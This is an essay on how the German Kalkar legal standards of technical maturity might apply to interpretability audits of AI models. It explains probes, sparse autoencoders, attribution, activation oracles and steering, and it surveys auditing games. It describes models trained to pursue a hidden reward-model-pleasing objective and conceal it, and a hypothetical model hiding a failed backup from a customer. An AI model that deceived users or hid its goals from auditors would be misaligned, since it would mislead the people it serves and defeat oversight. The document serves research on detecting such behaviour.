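# Interpretability-based model audits and the legal standard of the state of science

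## Three legal levels of technical maturity, and the question for model audits

The companies that build the most capable AI models can examine a model's internal computations before releasing it, and some do. They look for tendencies that ordinary testing may miss, such as a readiness to deceive users or a goal that training produced by accident. The techniques are new, and researchers still disagree about how much they reveal. Whether a developer must use them depends partly on the law, because many safety and liability rules judge a manufacturer against the technical or scientific knowledge of the day.

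In a hypothetical case, a company releases a model that writes and runs software for its customers. Months later, the model hides a failed backup from a customer, who loses years of records. In court, the customer's expert cites a published method for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal state, and argues that the company would have caught the tendency by using it. The company answers that the method had worked only in research experiments and that hardly any competitor used it. If both sides are right about the facts, the outcome depends on how mature a method must be before a developer has a duty to use it.

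### Models, activations and audits

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are among the companies that develop them. At its core, such a model has a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. The model processes a piece of text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the one before. The list computed at one layer for one piece of text is an *activation*. Activations interest auditors because they can contain information that does not appear in the model's answer.

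In *black-box* testing, an auditor gives the model questions or tasks and can judge only its outputs. In *white-box* testing, she also has access to the weights and activations. An *audit*, in this field, is an investigation of a model for hidden or unwanted tendencies, and it is interpretability-based if the investigators use white-box tools. These tools include probes (small classifiers that read one property from an activation), sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite an activation as a few features, many of which people can label) and attribution methods (calculations of how much each part contributed to an output). Developers usually report their findings in a *system card*, a document they publish with a model to describe its capabilities and safety tests.

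### The Kalkar decision

Legislators who regulate technology usually refer to an outside body of knowledge rather than write the technical details into a statute, and they have used many different phrases to do so. The German gas and water association DVGW reports that legal writers have counted about forty such clauses in German legislation, from the accepted rules of the art of building to "new, established scientific findings", and it blames the variety for some legal uncertainty. German lawyers now classify these phrases using a system that goes back to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1*, a decision of 8 August 1978 about a nuclear reactor.

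On 18 December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial construction permit for the SNR-300 at Kalkar, a prototype fast breeder reactor, which produces plutonium fuel while it runs. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every precaution against damage that was necessary in light of the state of science and technology. The higher administrative court in Münster thought this was an inadequate legal basis for a technology with such far-reaching consequences. According to the abstract *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, the court ruled on 18 August 1977 that the section conflicted with the constitution insofar as it also allowed fast breeders, citing the separation of powers and parliamentary democracy among its grounds.

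The Federal Constitutional Court disagreed and upheld the section. The judges held that parliament could use open wording as long as it settled the essential questions itself. To show the effect of open wording, they compared three ways of tying a legal duty to technical progress. In each, parliament leaves it to authorities, and to the courts in a dispute, to determine what the wording means and keep that meaning up to date.

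The decision does not bind AI developers. It concerned reactor licences, and the passage on the three levels answered a constitutional objection about vagueness. But the scale is now used well beyond nuclear law. In *Standardization and the state of the art*, Germany's Commission for Occupational Health and Safety and Standardization (KAN) treats it as a widely accepted model for product safety in general.

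### What an authority must establish at each level

The lowest level is that of the *accepted rules of technology*. The complete decision, in the Chinese translation published by Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, gives a 1968 statute on the safety of work equipment as an example. An authority that applies such a statute has a fairly easy task, because it only has to find out what most practitioners think. KAN, citing a 1996 ruling of the Federal Administrative Court, adds that practitioners must also have tried the rule in the field. A technical standard can help prove that a rule is accepted, since the Federal Supreme Court held in 1988 that the standards of DIN, the German standards body, reflect accepted practice. In 1998 the same court warned that a standard may also lag behind accepted practice.

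At this level, the legal duty always trails the technology, because a method counts only after most of a profession has adopted it. The customer with the lost records would have a hard time here, because the company's point about its competitors would be central. Frontier AI adds a difficulty that mechanical engineering does not have. So few companies build these models that a change at one or two of them could turn a minority practice into a majority one. The result also depends on whether outside auditors and academic researchers count as practitioners.

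The court's example of the *state of the art* standard was the federal statute on air pollution and other emissions. This standard is set at the front of technical development, so a method can qualify before the profession as a whole has recognised it. This removes most of the law's lag behind technology but makes the facts harder to establish. Authorities and courts can no longer rely on what most practitioners accept, and have to engage with engineers' disagreements to work out which measures are necessary, suitable and appropriate. In the backup case, a judge would hear experts on whether the method works on models of this kind, and the number of competitors who use it would matter much less.

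The Atomic Energy Act set the highest standard, the "state of science and technology", or *state of science* for short. The applicant must take the precautions that are necessary according to the latest scientific knowledge. When expert reports contradict each other, the authority has to take a position on the scientific dispute itself. The Federal Constitutional Court acknowledged that this reduced legal certainty, but accepted the loss for the sake of what it called a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". It reasoned that rigid safety rules would hold back technical development, and with it the protection of the people the statute was meant to protect. It also expected the uncertainty to shrink as regulations, administrative practice and case law clarified what the phrase required.

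Beginning with a 1985 ruling on the Wyhl reactor, German courts declined to replace the licensing authority's view of a scientific controversy with their own. The Hessian Administrative Court summarised the case law this way in a letter of February 2008, which Rülle-Hengesbach (2008) quotes in a brief for claimants against the Biblis nuclear plant. This restraint depends on an authority having already studied the question. In a damages suit between a customer and an AI company, there may be no such authority, and the judge would then have to weigh the competing experts directly.

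On this scale, stricter duties for the developer can extend to less mature methods. A duty set at the accepted rules extends only to methods with a long record, while one set at the state of science can extend to a method that researchers described last month.

### Disagreement over the middle level

Lawyers who cite Kalkar agree on the order of the levels but much less on what the middle one, the state of the art, contains. In Donald Kommers's English version of the Federal Constitutional Court's decision, the state of the art "does not require general recognition and practical confirmation". In the Judicial Yuan's more guarded translation, recognition and practical confirmation alone do not decide whether something belongs to the state of the art. Under this wording, a record of success in practice is still good evidence, but the lack of one does not necessarily rule something out.

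Later German ordinances give practice more weight. KAN reports that the rules on hazardous substances and on industrial safety define the state of the art as the development stage of advanced processes, equipment or operating methods, and direct users in particular to comparable ones that have proved successful in practice. Guides for standards committees come close to a market test, because under them a standard should be revised once a new technology is stable and established on the market. KAN takes that as the point at which the technology counts as state of the art.

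The European Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive is narrower still. According to section 161, again as KAN summarises it, a manufacturer meets the state of the art by using the most effective technical means generally available on the market at a reasonable cost, given the price of that category of machine and the seriousness of the harm. The manufacturer need not adopt solutions that are still in development. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules, the Blue Guide, instead assumes that harmonised European standards reflect the "generally acknowledgeable state of the art". That phrase brings general recognition into the middle level, although the Kalkar judges had assigned it to the lowest.

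These differences would change the result for a tool that a laboratory has built for its own models and does not sell. Under the Kalkar wording, the tool could be state of the art as soon as competent engineers can show that it works. Under the German ordinances, the result would depend largely on whether the tool, or something comparable, had already succeeded in practice. A court that used the machinery guide's definition would probably exclude the tool, since no other developer could buy it. The drafters of all these texts had machines, chemicals and factories in mind, so it is unclear how far their conditions apply to software that companies develop in-house. All the definitions require that the method has left the experimental stage. The sensible working definition of the middle level is therefore an advanced method whose practical suitability is secure, whether or not most practitioners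 have accepted it.

In American product liability cases, lawyers often use "state of the art" to mean the scientific and technical knowledge that was available, or that a manufacturer could have discovered, when it sold the product. That meaning is closer to the top level of the German scale than to the middle one, so the phrase may refer to quite different duties in an American judgment and a German ordinance.

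### Whether present feasibility limits the state of science

The conflict over the top level is sharper, but the text of the Kalkar decision can resolve it. KAN cites Kalkar when it summarises the state of science and technology as "what is technically feasible at the present time". If that were right, this level would add little to the state of the art, because a developer could always answer that no reliable tool existed yet.

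The Federal Constitutional Court said nearly the opposite. In the Judicial Yuan's translation, the applicant must take the precautions that are necessary according to the newest scientific knowledge, and if technology cannot yet deliver them, the authority may not grant the licence. The court concluded that present technical feasibility does not limit the necessary precaution. The limit in KAN's summary does appear in the judgment, but the judges rejected it. The court also said that the statute commits authorities to the best possible protection against dangers and risks, which would be hard to reconcile with a cap at present feasibility. KAN's article carries a note that it is not a legal opinion and that it takes its court references from a 2016 expert report. On this point the judgment should prevail over the summary.

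The strict reading allows some risk. The judges held that requiring a legislator to exclude every conceivable harm with absolute certainty would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and forbid almost every technology that needs a permit. An authority may grant a licence once harm is practically excluded according to the state of science and technology. The risk that remains lies beyond the bounds of practical reason, and the whole population has to bear this residual risk. The graver the possible harm, the lower its probability must be. In *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, the German jurist Marburger (1981) stated the same rule in terms of effort. A higher-ranking legal interest or a larger threatened harm requires more effort to prevent the harm.

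The word "necessary" sets a further limit. The newest knowledge has to support the need for a precaution, and a paper that reports a new technique does not establish that need by itself. Suppose researchers show that a probe can pick out deceptive answers in one small model. This finding becomes a reason for a duty only together with evidence that models of the kind on sale may deceive in harmful ways and that cheaper tests would miss the deception. However, the customer's expert would not need most of the field to agree with her. Under the Judicial Yuan's text, an authority must draw on all scientifically and technically defensible knowledge and judge without arbitrariness, which leaves room for a well-supported minority view.

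The judges also considered how to estimate the danger of a machine with no operating history. They observed that forecasts of harm normally rest on how often similar things went wrong in the past, and that where experience is short, the legislator has to reason from simulations. Researchers who study model audits have a similar problem, because nobody has a list of a released model's hidden tendencies to check an auditor's findings against. They therefore train a known tendency into a test model and see whether investigators can find it.

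In liability law, unlike licensing, no authority can withhold a licence in advance, so the question behind the strict reading arises only after the damage. Some liability regimes give the producer a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow the defect to be discovered. Under such a regime, a missing precaution that would have prevented a reactor from being licensed at Kalkar may help the manufacturer.

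### From the levels to tests for an audit method

The three levels translate into questions that one can put to any audit technique, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Level | Question about the technique | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| State of science | Have researchers published it with sound scientific support, and do current findings make such a check necessary? | Experiments, replications, comparisons with simpler methods |
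| State of the art | Has it worked in practice? | Audits of released models, or of test models that are truly comparable |
| Accepted rules of technology | Have most practitioners tried it and accepted it? | Routine use at several developers, technical standards, surveys of experts |

A technique need not move through the three levels in order. Companies can adopt a procedure widely because it is cheap or because customers ask for it, while the scientific support for it stays weak. Such a procedure might pass for an accepted rule and still fall short of a standard based on the newest knowledge. The company in the backup example describes the reverse case, in which a technique has strong published support but is little used.

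The word "comparable" in the middle row, which comes from the German ordinances, will cause most of the difficulty. An investigator who finds a tendency that colleagues planted in a small model has shown that the tool can work when there is something to find. A released model is larger and may have no unwanted tendencies, and any it does have arose unintentionally. How far success with planted tendencies counts as practical proof for released models is first a technical question and then a legal one, and the answer may differ between tools.

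## How probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution methods read a model

With any of these tools, an auditor first runs text through the model and stores the activations from one or more layers. An activation has thousands of numbers and nobody can read it directly, so each tool converts it into something a person can judge, such as a score, a labelled feature, a diagram or a sentence. The tools differ in what researchers train and in how they know the right answer during training. Those differences affect how far success on a model with a planted tendency carries over to a released model.

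### Probes

To train a probe for deception, the auditor needs labelled examples, such as a thousand answers in which the model deceived a user and a thousand honest ones on similar subjects. She runs them through the model and stores one activation for each, along with its label. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the probe's weights until the probe's scores separate the two groups as well as possible. She then tests the probe on examples she held back from training.

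The usual probe is a single formula:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·x is the sum of the numbers in the activation, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the total s = w·x + b into a score p between 0 and 1. For example, with a two-number activation x = (0.9, 0.4), weights w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the total is 1.8 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.4, and p is about 0.60.

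The auditor has to choose the score at which she treats an answer as suspicious. This answer counts as deceptive at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Its score of 0.60 means a 60 per cent chance of deception only if about 60 per cent of the held-back answers with similar scores were deceptive, and if the text under audit resembles the training examples.

A high score shows that the activation contains information correlated with the label. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare linear probes to thermometers inserted into a network's hidden layers, and point out that finding information there does not explain how the model uses it. For example, a model that continues a crime novel needs to represent which character is lying, and it can do so without deceiving its user. Carelessly chosen examples are another source of error. If most of the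 deceptive answers in the training set were about money, the probe may have learned to detect financial topics instead of deception.

A low probe score is also hard to interpret, because the information may be at another layer or in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect. A probe is useful only if the auditor already knows which property to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires no labels, so an auditor can use one to search for concepts she has not thought of. Models seem to represent many more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. An SAE addresses this by converting the model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, in which each entry ideally stands for one concept.

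It has two parts. The encoder f takes an activation h and computes a list of feature strengths, z = f(h), most of which are zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

ĥ = b + Dz

D is a dictionary with one direction for each feature, and b is a constant offset. The rebuilt activation ĥ is therefore the offset plus a handful of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the common training loss, which researchers average over a large set of activations:

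loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Ω(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows as more features become active or as active features become stronger, and λ sets its weight.

To see the penalty's effect, suppose the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the offset is zero, and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly from the first two directions, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, at strength 2.0. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the strengths, it is 2.8λ with two features and 2.0λ with one, so training favours the single feature. Real dictionaries are much larger. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes one with 16 million features for activations from GPT-4.

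Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping only the k strongest features for each input. The choice of k can matter a great deal. In a synthetic experiment with 128 known features, cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues, recovery fell from 98.4 per cent at k = 20 to 23.4 per cent at k = 50. Nobody can run this check on a real language model, because its true features are unknown.

The loss does not require a feature to mean anything to a person. After training, a researcher, or more often another language model, labels a feature by looking at the passages where it is strongest and writing down what they have in common. One then tests the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text, preferably including near misses. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that such a test cannot distinguish a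 label that captures what the feature does from one that captures something correlated with it. A label of the second kind may fail when the data change. In several settings that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, common interpretability scores were similar for trained models and for models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

Some features are *dead*, meaning that practically no text activates them, so they take up room in the dictionary without being useful to the auditor. *Splitting* occurs when the SAE distributes one concept over several features. Deception might appear as separate features for white lies, contract fraud and bluffing in games, and an auditor who watches only one will miss the rest. In *absorption*, which is harder to notice, a narrow feature takes over part of a broader feature's role, and the broader feature stays at zero where one would expect it to be active.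 A general feature for false statements might be inactive on a false backup report because a feature for backup reports already carries that information. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as proof that the information is absent. An auditor can use an active feature with a well-tested label as a lead, but cannot clear a model because its deception feature is inactive.

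The SAE may also lose information that the model needs. To check this, researchers replace the original activation with the rebuilt one, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) turns this comparison into a statistical guarantee about the model's overall prediction error. In Llama-3-8B, an open model, the later layers passed much more easily than the early and middle ones. The guarantee covers only predictive behaviour, not the accuracy of the feature labels.

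### Attribution methods

A feature can be active and still have no influence on the answer. Attribution methods estimate how much influence each feature has. The simplest one multiplies a feature's activation by its gradient, which is the rate at which the output score would change if the feature became slightly stronger. For example, a feature with an activation of 3.0 and a gradient of 0.2 adds about 3.0 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the score of "completed" as the next word in a backup report.

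The estimate assumes that the effect grows linearly from zero to 3.0, which is often untrue in a large network. Suppose the score rises with the feature up to a strength of 2.0 and then levels off. At 3.0 the gradient is zero, so the calculated contribution is also zero, although removing the feature would lower the score. Researchers therefore use attribution mainly to find candidates for a direct test.

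The same kind of calculation can cover connections between components. Edge attribution patching, for example, uses gradients to search for the smallest part of a network that carries out a given task. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) criticises earlier versions for treating a component as equally relevant at every position in the text. In a long software task, a component may matter only where the error message appears, and averaging over the whole transcript could hide its effect.

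*Attribution graphs* combine many such estimates into a diagram of how the model got from one prompt to one output. Drawing one requires a substitute for the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) made one by replacing the multi-layer perceptrons, the hard-to-read blocks that do much of the processing within each layer, with a *cross-layer transcoder*. They trained this network to imitate the blocks' output using sparse features that people can interpret. Software such as the open-source library *circuit-tracer* then computes the direct effect of every active feature and input word on the other features and on the output. Error nodes in the graph represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

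In an example that Šekrst and Geld discuss, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The attribution graph showed that a "Texas" feature became active before the answer "Austin". This suggested a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer, which the researchers tested by suppressing the Texas feature and putting a California feature in its place. The original model then answered "Sacramento".

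Without such a test, a graph primarily describes the replacement model, and it describes the original only as far as the replacement is faithful. Matching outputs are weak evidence of faithfulness, because two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs on every test. Graphs also take considerable work for each prompt and are incomplete. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes them as only partially revealing the model's steps. A graph can give an auditor a plausible chain of steps for one prompt and a list of features worth changing.

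### Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

Auditors need training to interpret feature lists and graphs. Activation oracles and NLAs produce ordinary sentences instead, which makes them easier to use, but auditors are also more likely to believe their mistakes.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made an oracle by giving a copy of the target model additional training. To use it, the auditor first runs a text through the target model and stores activations from one layer. She then writes a question, such as "Does the assistant know that the task failed?", and puts a placeholder in front of it for each stored activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the stored activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

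h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector. The added vector has the direction of the stored activation and the length of the oracle's own activation, so activations from different layers are added at a comparable scale. The oracle then writes an answer.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples of three types. Some were questions about instructions in a conversation's system prompt, such as whether the assistant should sound formal. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the stored activations. The researchers knew the right answer to every example, but an auditor who asks about a concealed goal has no known answer to check against and has to rely on the oracle's skill carrying over to that question.

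The oracle was not trained to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues found that it often guesses wrongly. The question can also suggest an answer, so an oracle asked about deception can write something plausible about deception with little support from the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, *text inversion*. The oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, in which case the auditor learns nothing she could not have learned by reading the transcript.

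As a partial remedy, Bauer and colleagues draw several answers and keep a case only if most of them agree. In a test where the oracle had to name a secret word, 46.6 per cent of single answers were correct. When they drew ten answers per case and required at least 80 per cent to agree, 94.3 per cent were correct, but only 19.4 per cent of the cases remained. This method also does not remove errors that the oracle makes consistently.

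A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built theirs from two copies of the target model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The *verbalizer* receives an activation where a word would normally enter and describes it in four or five short passages. The *reconstructor*, a copy cut off at the layer under study, computes an activation from this text alone. The training error is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations.

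Both copies need preliminary training because an untrained verbalizer produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read short texts and describe what a language model might be processing at the end of each, then trained both copies on these descriptions. Next, they trained the reconstructor by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial style helped keep the text readable. They measured quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

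This training rewards text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. Šekrst and Geld object that such text only has to identify the activation, and can do so even if it describes it wrongly. An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this objection. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one with normal starting descriptions and one with deliberately false ones. By the end, they explained 70 and 68 per cent of the variance respectively. Yet 99.3 per cent of the claims from the NLA with the false start were implausible given the text that the model had read. Even with the normal start, only 7.6 per cent of the claims were plausible by the end, down from 21 per cent before reinforcement learning.

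Those figures come from a small model and little training data. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger Anthropic model, did better. About 64 per cent of its claims about the theme of a text and 24 per cent of its claims about details were plausible. Yet it rebuilt activations slightly less accurately than the small NLAs, so reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether an NLA's claims are true.

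Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA text for themes and giving a specific claim more weight if it recurs at neighbouring words. In their tests, recurring claims were more often true, but the researchers could only test claims about the input text, which can be checked against that text. A claim that the model privately suspects a test can't be checked this way, and it is unknown how well the rules of thumb work for such claims. The verbalizer is also a capable language model that may add its own inferences. An NLA writes about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) for each activation, which makes it impractical to cover more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript.

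### Steering as a causal check

In *steering*, the researcher changes an activation while the model is running and observes whether its behaviour changes. She chooses a direction Δ and adds it to the activation h:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push. The direction can come from an SAE's dictionary, the difference between activations on two contrasting prompts, or an edited NLA text.

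Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an edited text to test whether Claude Opus 4.6 plans its rhymes. They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", which the model normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA text at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the outputs as the steering direction. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

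The edit contained the word "mouse", so the push might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt showed a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed only "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text, the resulting push produced more odd numbers than a random direction did. This is better evidence that the content of the edit mattered, although the behaviour itself was fragile and did not seem to recur with the public version of the model.

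The random direction is there because any large disturbance can change what a model does. In older experiments, Anthropic varied the strength of feature steering from −20 to 20 and found that the model's general abilities declined markedly outside the range from −5 to 5. SAE experiments need a further precaution. If a researcher replaces the activation with an edited reconstruction, she also discards everything the SAE failed to capture, and that loss alone may alter the answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a version that changes only the chosen features, from strengths z to z′, and keeps the rest:

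h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Even when a well-controlled intervention succeeds, it may not show how the model normally produces its answer. The survey describes a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which the steering direction had two components. One was correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output. The other could affect the output but was normally dormant. The intervention passed a signal from the first component to the second, changing the answer through a pathway the model did not otherwise use. A failed intervention is just as ambiguous, because another pathway may take over when a researcher blocks one.

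Steering can therefore support the claim that changing a certain internal state changes behaviour. Showing that the state caused the behaviour in a particular transcript takes more evidence, and identifying what the state is takes still more. Šekrst and Geld point out that in the odd-number experiment the state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, and steering would look the same in each case.

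### From a transcript to a written finding

If the company in the backup case had audited its model before release, it would have started by choosing transcripts. Automated tests can produce thousands of them and flag the odd ones, but people decide which situations to simulate and what counts as odd. If no test includes a failed backup, even the best probe will have no activations from that situation to read.

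Suppose one transcript does show the model reporting success after an error message. The auditors then choose a tool, a layer and the positions in the text to examine, and these choices can change the result. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured evaluation awareness, they sampled 50 random positions from each answer. On one test, the NLA detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed in writing, apparently because the sample mostly missed the relevant passage.

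A researcher then reads the output and forms a hypothesis, such as that the model's activations still contained the error when it wrote "completed". A language model can also run the tools and propose hypotheses. When there are many outputs, it grades them too, following instructions that people have to write and check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it difficult to write instructions that separated real references to a test from descriptions of a task's format. Two of the researchers graded 186 NLA texts by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97 per cent.

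As a control, the auditors then apply the same measurement to ordinary transcripts to learn how often it raises a false alarm, and someone has to read the transcripts it flags. In the evaluation-awareness study, the grader flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.

Auditors also need to test the hypothesis with a method that does not share the first tool's weaknesses. Depending on the case, they can steer the model, draw an attribution graph, vary the prompt or search the training data for a cause. If the results disagree, they revise the hypothesis and test again. Here too, the auditors decide how many failed attempts to allow before dropping a lead and how much agreement to require before reporting one.

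The last step is to put the finding into words. "The model hid the failure" is a much stronger claim than "information about the failure was present when the model reported success". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this choice when Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator and gave its own answer without mentioning the conflict. The NLA text referred to deception only at the answer, not before it, so they concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Another team could have read the same output as a warning sign, and opposing experts in a later lawsuit might well disagree on this point.

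## Auditing games: can investigators find a planted objective?

When an auditor finds nothing suspicious in a released model, her results don't show whether the model is harmless or she missed something. Researchers can grade an audit if they use a test model trained to have a known tendency, called a *planted behaviour*. In an *auditing game*, investigators search for the planted behaviour without being told what it is. A red team prepares the model behind a strict information barrier, and a blue team investigates it and submits a report.

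### A model that aims to please its grader

The best-known game, in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), builds on a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. The chatbot learns to give answers that earn high scores from a *reward model*, a second model trained to imitate human ratings. Reward models make mistakes, so a chatbot could learn to pursue high scores even when that makes its answers worse for the user.

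The researchers invented 52 such mistakes. In one, reward models give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even if the dish is an omelette. They then trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on generated blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts that presented the mistakes as real. This alone did not make the model exploit them. In a second phase, the researchers reinforced the model for exploiting 47 of the mistakes and left out the other five. At first the model readily admitted that it wanted a high score, so they also trained it not to reveal its reasons.

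The five held-out mistakes tested what the model had learned. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models like them. If the model had only learned 47 separate habits, it would have had no reason to show the other five. But it did exploit mistakes that training had never reinforced, so Anthropic concluded that it had acquired a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

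Four teams investigated this model without knowing how it had been made. Their access to the model varied. Three teams could search a representative sample of its training data, while the fourth had no data. After an open investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked it to identify the cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. A team succeeded if it identified systematic errors in reward models as the cause and produced the full list.

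The three teams with access to the training data succeeded and the fourth failed. A single researcher on the best-performing team found the decisive documents in 90 minutes.

### Whether the sparse autoencoder was necessary

That team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active SAE features until it found one that responded to training passages about reward-model mistakes. At first the researchers thought they had extracted hidden knowledge from the model. They then entered the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to the query, and it found the incriminating documents equally well. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems with unintended behaviour, so similarity of topic was enough to find them.

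The teams also tried methods that needed only the model's answers. They catalogued its odd replies and asked it to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of a supposedly private note and let the model continue it, which sometimes showed that it was deliberately avoiding mention of reward models. But a team made its breakthrough when it found the documents, because it could then read the list of mistakes or question the model about them directly. The SAE was therefore one of several routes to the documents, and access to training data mattered more in this game than access to activations.

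After the game, researchers who knew the answer examined eight techniques more systematically. One relies on a language model's ability to write any part in a conversation. The training in secrecy had mostly concerned the assistant's part, so the researchers had the model write the user's lines or continue a third-person description of the assistant. The model revealed information about reward-model mistakes in 1.2 per cent of samples when writing the user's lines and in 11.4 per cent when continuing the descriptions. It did so in 2.4 per cent of samples when given an empty prompt, so having it write the user's lines was hardly effective.

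The follow-up study also found a use for SAEs that semantic search could not match. If an auditor wants to know why the model put chocolate in an omelette, searching the training data with the recipe as the query returns more recipes. The SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe included features for reward-model mistakes. By switching these features on and off, the researchers could establish that they caused the model to add chocolate. This is stronger evidence than the 90-minute win because the intervention links an internal state to a specific behaviour. Even so, Anthropic wrote that its work did not yet show whether interpretability was valuable for audits in practice.

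The original auditors also had the advantage of an SAE trained on the planted documents. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used a standard SAE. They planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and it again generalised to held-out mistakes. Among the 20 most active features, they found one that responded when the model exploited quite different mistakes, for example by recommending a film or urging the user to vote. The feature also responded to the documents about reward models, which suggests that one internal mechanism lay behind many of the behaviours.

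An auditor might still have overlooked this feature. In the original Llama model, it responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry terms, and machine learning is only one of several topics it is linked to. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game and say they do not know whether the feature would have led a team to the objective. The two techniques based on other speaking roles, which had occasionally worked on the model in the original study, revealed almost nothing on the new one. The replication therefore supports the claim that such an objective leaves internal traces, but nobody has repeated the teams' success on the new model.

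### AI agents in the auditor's role

Four teams are too few for statistics, and a human team cannot play the same game twice because it already knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, used language models as the investigators. These agents can start again with no memory of earlier games, so researchers can give a tool to half of them and measure the difference in success rates, called the tool's *uplift*.

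One agent could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. It succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts at the reward-model game and tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings with another process, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Anthropic calls interpretability tools and semantic search "key" to winning, but both percentages are for agents with the complete set of tools, so they do not measure how much white-box access helps. A second agent, which relied on conversation alone, held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in other test models, although a person then had to review many transcripts that were only potentially worrying. The two agents' results are hard to compare because finding those behaviours was a different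 task from explaining a concealed motive.

The 42 per cent result also calls for caution because the researchers developed and tested the agent on the same game. They took precautions but acknowledge that the result may be unrepresentative. Agents also lose track during long investigations in ways that people don't, so a tool may help a human auditor less or more than it helps an agent.

*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) promoted this kind of measurement as a way for the field to make progress. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that great science comes from new concepts, which cannot be compared numerically with the old ones. His objection applies to auditing games in at least one respect, because a game can only score investigators on tendencies that somebody thought to plant. A rising score is little evidence that investigators could find tendencies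 nobody has imagined.

### Secrets that simpler methods also uncover

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compare white-box and black-box tools more directly in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. One family of models gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third gave advice that assumed the user was a man or a woman. The auditor, a smaller language model, was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret from a single exchange and the output of one tool.

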